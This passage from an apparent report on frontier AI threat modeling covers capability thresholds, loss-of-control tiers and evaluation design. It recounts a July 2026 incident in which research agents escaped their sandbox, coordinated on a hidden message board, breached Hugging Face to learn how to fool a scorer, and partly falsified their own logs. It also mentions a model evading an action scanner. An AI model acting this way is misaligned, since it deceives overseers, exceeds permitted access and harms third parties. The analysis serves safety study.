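Finally, somebody or something has to cause the harm, since self-improvement doesn't kill anyone by itself. It might produce a model that can design a new pathogen before anyone has tested for that ability, and the analyst would then need the biological threat model to describe the remaining steps to harm. Or it might produce a model that people can no longer control.

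OpenAI has recently given more support to the worry about oversight. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late 2026, it reported that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. It proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the first depending on whether developers can still monitor their models. OpenAI also argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If that is right, a low propensity for bad behaviour isn't enough to rule out loss of control.

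That claim is about systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which is a different capability from automating research, though a model good at both would be especially hard to contain.

### Autonomy, replication and undermined safeguards

Three of OpenAI's research categories describe what a model would need in order to cause severe harm without human direction.

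**Long-range autonomy** is a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete a High threat model, such as a cyberattack. This includes deceiving people if the plan requires it. When a model has this ability and is rated High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI suggests requiring a Safeguards Report on misalignment.

In a long task, a series of acceptable steps can produce a bad outcome. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that worked around a scanner meant to check its actions. Each step could look harmless, although the model wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was trying to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and turned such incidents into new evaluations. A threat model that only lists forbidden actions would have missed this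 case, so analysts also have to consider the combined effect of a model's actions.

**Autonomous replication and adaptation** is an AI system's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and to commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI counts only cases that don't also rely on abilities it tracks elsewhere. This keeps the categories from overlapping, but it makes the threat model oddly narrow. A model that needed servers could earn money to rent them, or it could break into someone else's, which would take cyber skill. A realistic pathway would probably combine the two, so someone has to be responsible for combined pathways.

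**Undermining safeguards** includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the AI systems that monitor the model, and planting flaws in the code that protects against it. OpenAI wants to know both whether a model can do these things and whether it is inclined to. The company may rely for a while on the good behaviour of a model that can sabotage a monitor but apparently never tries. If a model tries and fails, the company is relying on the next model being no better at sabotage.

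OpenAI's governance framework combines such abilities into three tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model is roughly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

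Anthropic's published risk reports on misaligned behaviour deal with the same type of actor. The analyst assesses the model much as a company would assess a possibly disloyal employee. A model that writes much of a company's code could plant a flaw in it, or deliberately do poor work on safety research, and the analyst has to argue either that it wouldn't or that somebody would catch it. Starting from the model's place inside the company helps because the analyst knows what it can access. OpenAI's tiers describe how capable and stealthy a model is, but not what permissions it has.

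### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 there was a real case of the kind these threat models describe. The account below comes mainly from OpenAI, which investigated itself with outside security advisers, and from three independent researchers.

That May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It ran copies of them as agents, each working on a task with tools such as a computer terminal. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, for most tasks, from each other. On 12 May some of them began leaving messages for others in shared internal software, and by the end of the month some had also reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used and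 had rebuilt the software by 8 July. The rebuild wiped the message board, but the leaders handling the response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

By the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents.

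OpenAI had run the evaluation, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, to find out how dangerous its models were. Testers measure a model's full ability by using a version that rarely refuses, so OpenAI had left off many of the protections in its customers' models. It had tested the sandbox and believed it would hold. It had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but didn't run them on this evaluation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

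That explanation is circular. A company runs an evaluation because it doesn't yet know what a model can do. If it uses an estimate of what the model can do to decide how closely to watch it, the models it understands least may get the least supervision.

### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, and days before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any ExploitGym task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The paper's conclusion differs from early accounts, which described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

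The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained each answer by hacking the intended target, and would fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. The agents had already done enough to pass, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers.

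OpenAI lists cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, which sounds closer to the earlier accounts. But its report also describes agents that were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer. Both explanations could be true if the agents went onto the internet to look for answers and stayed there because they were worried about the scorer.

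The difference matters to the analyst because agents that aim to satisfy a scorer may tamper with anything they think it reads, including the logs that people need to work out what happened. If the agents had been seeking the answers themselves, OpenAI could have addressed the problem by restricting access to them.

The evidence about the agents' motives has limits. The investigators read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, with a lot of help from AI, and a model's written reasoning may not show everything that drives its behaviour. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they published, although they wrote that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Still, the agents repeatedly stated the same concern in messages and reasoning that they had no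 apparent reason to think people would read, which makes the conclusion fairly convincing.

### What the threat model lacked

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had foreseen the general pathway by which a model with cyber skills and long-range autonomy could escape its sandbox. But it lacked a version of this threat model for its own evaluations, with realistic assumptions about the agents and the people watching them.

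The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. An evaluation may not count as deployment, since nobody is using the model for practical work. But for threat models in which the AI system is the actor, this evaluation was about as risky as any use OpenAI could have chosen, because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, with fewer protections than a customer's model would have, on exercises that rewarded breaking into systems.

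The analyst would also have needed to consider the task itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that caused most of the trouble had also done an extraordinary amount of reasoning. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and no acceptable way to give up is under strong pressure to cheat, even if it behaves well on ordinary work. This motive is much more mundane than a wish for power, and an analyst looking for a scheming AI could easily overlook it.

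The number of agents also matters. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments that could teach the group something useful. A test of a single agent would have underestimated what they could do together.

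It would also have missed how the agents affected one another. Some read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted a six-minute deadline and permission it had no authority to give. If one agent in a thousand is willing to break a rule and can persuade the rest, the analyst learns very little from the agents' average propensity to break it.

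The last gap was between noticing a warning sign and understanding it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. A security engineer who finds an exposed password will replace it and may not investigate further. An analyst with a loss-of-control threat model would ask why agents were using the password, whether other agents knew about it, and whether it was safe to restart them. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

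None of this amounts to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so it is weak evidence about a system that tries to keep itself running. It also counts somewhat against the idea that AI research will soon be automated, since hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. But the agents sustained a complicated joint project without human direction, and for most of that time nobody was trying to stop them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one people get.

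OpenAI's changes since July address each part of the problem. It trains models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, which should lower their propensity to join in. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, which limits their opportunities. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new environment, and it asks for safety cases.

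The improvement in monitoring is the easiest to check. OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the July records, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI had used lessons from the same incident to improve its monitors, so a case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

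These monitors rely partly on agents writing down what they are doing. In July the agents did so in detail, even when planning to falsify their logs. They would not have been stealthy enough to reach OpenAI's second tier for loss of control, because a monitor that read their reasoning could have caught them. A later model might not write down its plans, which would leave the same monitors with less evidence.

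## Turning a threat model into capability thresholds

Monitors of this kind use a lot of computing power, so a company sets capability thresholds to define how capable a model must be before it needs monitoring. The analyst's threat model may run to many pages, and somebody has to condense it into a sentence or two that colleagues can apply to a newly trained model.

### Why the thresholds are on capability

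A company wants to limit risk, meaning how likely severe harm is and how many people it would hurt. It can't measure this before release, because risk depends on how many people would attack, how well their targets would defend themselves and which other models the attackers could use instead. The company can much more easily test what its own model can do.

Capability is also easier to plan around. When Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that it had built the policy on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as biological skills that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Engineers can start on those safeguards before the model exists.

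OpenAI's first framework mixed capability with risk, because release depended on a model's score after safeguards. Goldman and Kahn's article in Fortune (2025) reported that Version 2 allowed OpenAI to consider releasing "high risk" models, where the limit had been "medium". The change is a smaller retreat than it sounds, because a very capable model with good enough safeguards could already have met the old limit. In Version 2, High describes what the model can do, so a model with High biological capability keeps that rating however good its filter is. The company has to argue separately that the filter works, which makes it harder to hide an alarming test result behind an optimistic view of the safeguards.

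Lawmakers often base thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, rather than on its capabilities, because computing power is easy to count. But two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how much they can help an attacker. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on these legal thresholds, unlike its Frontier Governance Framework.

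Capability thresholds don't account for changes outside the model, though. A hacking model would become less dangerous if hospitals replaced their old software, and a biology model would become more dangerous if a laboratory supplier stopped checking its customers, but capability tests would show neither change. A model just below a threshold may also get far weaker safeguards than one just above it, even though it is nearly as dangerous. Google DeepMind reduces this difference by applying some mitigations before a model reaches a critical capability level.

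The greatest loss may be that nobody has to state how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't give a number or even a rough level of confidence. The newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls Version 2 clearly better than its predecessor, but concludes that this omission means it "isn't much of a commitment".

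### From bottleneck to threshold

A capability threshold is based on a bottleneck that limits the harm. If a model with ability X would remove that bottleneck, it needs safeguards before an attacker can use it.

In one possible threat model, novices who try to grow a pathogen mostly fail in the laboratory because their procedures go wrong and they can't tell why. Ability X would then be the ability to get these novices through the laboratory work.

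The analyst may be wrong about the bottleneck. Perhaps most novices would fail earlier, when suppliers refused to sell them materials. The company would then spend months guarding against a model that is good at troubleshooting, while its evaluations would miss a model that helped people get past the suppliers' checks. OpenAI reduces this danger by testing more than one route. Its biological evaluations measure whether a model can provide useful information and whether it can work directly with outside tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. Bottlenecks also change over time. Once models have made laboratory work easy, something else will stop most attempts, and a threshold based on laboratory work will be out of date.

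Analysts also can't be sure that ability X would remove the bottleneck. A model may be able to diagnose why a culture died, but a novice who can't describe what is in the dish won't get the answer. An attacker may also get past the bottleneck with a model that lacks X. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. If that set contains two abilities, a model with only one of them stays below the level, but an attacker could get the other by hiring a technician or using another company's model.

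The argument also assumes that removing the bottleneck would cause much more harm. Suppose a novice's chance of success rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. With 50 attempts a year, there would be a successful attack about once every 200 years on average. An analyst will be alarmed by the hundredfold increase but may not be by the one-in-10,000 chance. The number of people an attack would kill matters more than either figure. If each successful attack killed a million people, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year.

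Finally, the conclusion follows only if safeguards would help. If anyone can already download a model with ability X, restricting another one achieves little. The argument can also miss a dangerous model. As the power-grid example showed, moderate help at every step can make an attack several times as likely to succeed, even though no single ability amounts to X.

### What High and Critical mean

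OpenAI's High threshold covers significant increases in existing threats, for example if a model lets a hundred more gangs do what the best gangs already do. OpenAI reserves Critical for a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent", such as a model attacking in a way that no defender has faced before.

The difference affects when OpenAI has to act. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate ones. Requiring safeguards earlier makes sense because police forces, hospitals and security companies have some practice dealing with existing threats but none with new ones. Self-improvement has the same two levels, based on how much a model helps with AI research.

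In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's example is a threat comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers most dangerous, which could cause millions of deaths. A model is also Critical if, connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. This second criterion includes threats that governments already regulate, so the weapon need not be new. The automation is new, and it removes the people who could lose their nerve, make mistakes or talk to the police.

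High doesn't mean "moderately dangerous", because a threat's novelty is separate from its severity. A large rise in attacks with known pathogens could kill far more people than a new hacking technique that defenders stop within a week. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it didn't use them in its practical work, so everything below High now has no label.

### The biology wording

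A model reaches the High threshold if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Analysts have to interpret most of the terms in this definition.

A **novice** needs only a basic technical background, so the term could cover both a student who has finished one year of biology and a graduate who has spent two summers in a laboratory. The difference in their lab performance could easily be larger than the difference the model makes to either of them. The choice of volunteers for a study therefore partly determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

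**Counterfactual** means relative to the 2021 baseline, so a model that only repeats a textbook gives no counterfactual assistance, even if its answer looks alarming. **Meaningful** is not quantified. It could refer to a large relative increase in a tiny chance, or to a chance high enough to worry about in absolute terms.

**Enables them to create** is harder to meet than "helps", since a person can get real help and still fail. But it is also more cautious than it could be, because a model that enabled novices to create a pathogen would count even if it were useless for the next stage, release.

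OpenAI groups biological and chemical threats into one category, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry could cross the threshold without the tests showing it.

### A borderline case

Two careful analysts can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a model reaches the High threshold. In a hypothetical large study, volunteers try to grow a harmless stand-in for a pathogen. Among people with one year of university biology, 2% succeed, with or without the model. Among graduates with a little laboratory experience, 20% succeed without the model and 45% succeed with it. Only 5% of the graduates succeed at the next step, turning the result into something usable, and the model doesn't improve that rate.

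One analyst decides that the model has crossed the threshold. The graduates have a basic technical background, and their chance of completing both steps has risen from 1% to 2.25%. More than doubling their chance seems meaningful to her because there are so many biology graduates.

Her colleague disagrees. He thinks "novice" was supposed to mean someone like the first-year students, who gained nothing. He also thinks the model hasn't enabled the graduates to create a weapon, because almost 98% of them still fail.

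Neither analyst has misread the sentence. OpenAI's description of the associated risk supports the first analyst's reading, since it refers to a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, and doubling the chance of success would increase both. Her answer also seems safer when a mistake could kill thousands of people, though a wrong High rating has drawbacks too, such as refusals that get in the way of honest biologists. The colleague's objection about novices is harder to answer from the text. The team could avoid much of the argument by agreeing, before anyone sees the results, on worked examples that show which volunteers count and how large an increase is enough.

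### The cyber wording

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws, which presumably means flaws useful to an attacker.

"Reasonably hardened" is the hardest phrase to apply. A bank with a security team on duty all night certainly qualifies and a home router with its factory password certainly doesn't, but a hospital that installs updates promptly and still runs an old scanner on the same network could go either way. If the analyst counts the hospital, a model crosses the threshold much sooner. "Automate" raises a similar problem, because a model might carry out an attack alone except for two corrections by a person. Two corrections hardly matter in a single attack,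 but a gang that wants to attack a thousand companies would need 2,000 of them, which is still a bottleneck.

The wording for Critical differs partly by one adverb, since it calls the targets simply "hardened". The other differences are clearer. The model has to either develop working exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels in many real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

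OpenAI had to apply this wording when it rated Astra. *Path to Astra* describes expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. One could question whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, although power companies and armies use browsers and operating systems too. OpenAI also had benchmark results, and said it based its conclusion on all the evidence together.

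### How four companies word their thresholds

The companies worry about the same kinds of attack but draw their lines in different places. This table paraphrases their thresholds.

| Company and document | Known biological or chemical weapons | Novel or more dangerous weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework Version 2 | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involved | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
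| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3 | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons | CB-2, as revised in version 3.3: could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon | No formal threshold in version 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels in version 3.0 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate critical level | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
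| Meta, Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 | Puts known medium-impact weapons within reach of people with low or moderate skill | Lets highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new properties | Automates the takeover of a well-protected corporate network, or exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe the attacker mainly by skill, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker mainly by resources. For example, a trained chemist with $5,000 is not a novice but has very few resources. A model that helped only that chemist could reach Google DeepMind's threshold without reaching OpenAI's High threshold.

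Google DeepMind's wording also makes a capability threshold depend partly on risk. To judge whether a model adds expected harm on a severe scale, the analyst needs some idea of how many people would attack and how often they would succeed, which capability thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. Meta's 2025 framework goes further, placing a model at the top level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. Good safeguards can therefore keep a model below Meta's top level, which isn't possible with OpenAI's thresholds.

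The widest gap is in cybersecurity. A model capable of hacking could trigger OpenAI's strictest rules without crossing any formal threshold at Anthropic, although Anthropic would still have to consider it in its Risk Reports as part of the overall risk.

Google DeepMind's levels in the table date from September 2025. Version 3.1 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, is still built around such levels. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version is the only framework update the company has published without a press release.

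### Vague wording

AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic admitted its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Most people at the companies would now agree that the wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tries to give more specific guidance in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on frontier frameworks to deal with a single kind of risk.

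At OpenAI, test scores inform the decision, but the Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This approach has some merit. A precise score would be easy to apply, but it would soon become outdated, and developers could train models to stay just below it.

A vague threshold also does less damage if a company treats doubtful cases as having crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it formally rated the model. The company could act before its analysts settled what "many" meant.

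### Companies setting their own limits

The Dukakis Institute, which advocates a public registry of AI capabilities, notes that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It credits the company with disclosing an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest, but complains that outsiders can't tell whether the rating has an equivalent at another developer. The table above suggests that it often doesn't.

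OpenAI has since proposed a series of shared capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that this would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. It wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

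InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article also notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code, and that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

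Another problem with perplexity is that it isn't tied to a bottleneck in a threat model. A model's perplexity could improve because it got better at predicting Victorian novels, which wouldn't make it more useful to a terrorist. Companies could use a general measure like this to decide when to look more closely, but they would still need thresholds for particular harms to know what to look for.

### Thresholds that move

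Companies also revise thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In version 3.3, dated 26 May, Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, compares the old and new wordings. The old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires the model to be able to do the work of world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could speed up a competent team considerably without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

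Anthropic argues that risk governance in a fast-moving field has to be iterative, and it publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in most updates. OpenAI calls its framework a living document. They are right that thresholds should change when the threat model does. For example, if a company learns that laboratory work isn't the bottleneck, it should stop testing for it.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company reworded a threshold to improve it or because the new wording was convenient. The company could address much of this suspicion by applying both the old and new wording to its current models and publishing both results. If the ratings were the same, it could fairly call the change a clarification.

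### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment, and to make the framework better reflect what future models can do and the environments they operate in. Axios and The Next Web described this as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention any change to the wording of the High and Critical thresholds.

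In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It hadn't promised to do so, and Version 2 was still in place when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Without the update, it is harder to tell whether the company met the requirement to halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused some of the work, set new safety and security requirements and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It also described Astra's safeguards in some detail, but it hasn't published a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

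On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the documents OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said the company was working on a framework to codify these guidelines. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a Version 3.

The new version will need to settle when OpenAI should run the tests. Under Version 2, OpenAI normally checks before deployment whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it can choose an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models justify one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on research models that OpenAI never meant to deploy.

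## Designing evaluations for a threshold

Evaluation scores are useful only if they measure the ability that the threshold describes. A threshold such as "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" can't be tested directly, so the analyst and the engineers who build evaluations have to translate it into tasks that can be scored. OpenAI wants its threat modeler to ensure that the evaluations "map to and cover" the severe risks, which are separate requirements. Each test should correspond to something in the threat model, and everything important in the threat model should have a test.

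### From steps to tests

For each step in the risk pathway, the analyst names the ability a model would need, finds a test for it or asks for a new one, and writes down what the test does not measure.

The table below does this for the gang that wants to black out a power grid. It includes the route the analyst had missed, in which the gang tricks an employee into revealing a password. The gang is invented, but the table uses real tests from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model; *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models; and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

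| Step | Ability a model would need | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Working out which power companies are vulnerable | None of these | The whole step |
| Trick an employee into revealing a password | Researching and deceiving a particular person | None of these | The whole step |
| Find a flaw | Finding unknown flaws in real software | FrontierCyber (Irregular): current products with no planted flaws | Old or specialised software |
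| Write an exploit | Turning a flaw into a working attack | ExploitBench: 41 published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser | Other kinds of software, and flaws the model can't have read about |
| Move through the network | Keeping up a long attack across many machines | The Last Ones (AISI): a simulated company network | Defenders who respond |
| Stay unnoticed | Hiding from security staff and software | Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Hiding throughout a long attack |
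| Cut the power | Attacking industrial controls | Cooling Tower (AISI): a simulated industrial site | Defenders, and the grid's own equipment |

The two steps without a test matter most. A model could fail every exploit test and still help the gang obtain passwords, so low scores on the other steps wouldn't show that it was safe.

The analyst should note which way each gap distorts the result. A network without defenders makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while a missing route makes it look safer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names some of these problems. "Construct validity" is whether a test measures the intended property, which is doubtful if V8 stands in for a power company's software. "Ecological validity" is whether the setting resembles real use, and "inference validity" is whether the conclusion follows from the measurement.

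The table can also show that a bottleneck has moved. Astra succeeded in all its attempts at Irregular's short tasks in network attack and in exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of its attempts at evasion, about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are rough because there were only 22 tasks in total. If they are right, exploiting flaws would no longer be the hardest step for a gang with unrestricted access to Astra, and the next test the team pays for should probably be about evasion.

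### What each kind of test can show

Question sets cost less to run than other kinds of test, and a team can run them on every new version of a model. For its TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then describe realistic mistakes and the failures that followed. The model has to work out what went wrong, and it can't look up the answers because the procedures aren't online. A good score shows that the model knows things a novice would need to know, but not that a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to do the work.

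In an automated task, the model attempts something and a program checks whether it worked. ExploitBench gives the model a flawed version of V8, along with the developers' fix and ordinary programming tools. It awards partial credit for 16 abilities, up to running arbitrary code. A working exploit is harder to dispute than a good essay about exploits, though the checking program can be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, couldn't reliably detect whether a model had exploited the intended flaw, so it used a second AI agent to audit the attempts.

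Most automated tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. AISI built The Last Ones to measure whether a model can combine them. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges in single skills, so an evaluator using only those challenges would have overestimated how often it could complete an attack.

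An attacker can retry after a failure, so a success rate of three in ten gives about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, which is true of The Last Ones because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The exercise also begins after the attacker has got into the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

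Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That difference could be due to chance, but the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. AISI is now adding active defences, so future models' attempts can also fail because they are detected.

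Experts can investigate an unexpected result, which a fixed test can't do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra on evading biosecurity screening, and one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen receive full credit. SecureBio's experts read the answer and doubted that the plan would be efficient or reliable, so the full marks overstated the plan's usefulness.

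Expert assessments are hard to repeat, and they depend on which targets the experts choose. OpenAI's testers reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The findings needn't conflict, because the teams attacked different systems. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would be more likely to conclude that Astra had met the definition of Critical than one who saw only Irregular's.

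### A laboratory trial with novices

None of these tests involves novices, the people OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes. To find out whether a model helps novices, researchers have to test them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The control group therefore had resources fairly close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making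 a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Staff assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The largest difference on an individual task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though people with models succeeded about six days earlier.

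So few people completed the core tasks that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

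In a statistical analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled the five tasks and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis gave a direct estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Small gains can compound along a risk pathway, but this estimate is well below the 2.9 that results from multiplying the single-task figure across the three tasks. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had succeeded.

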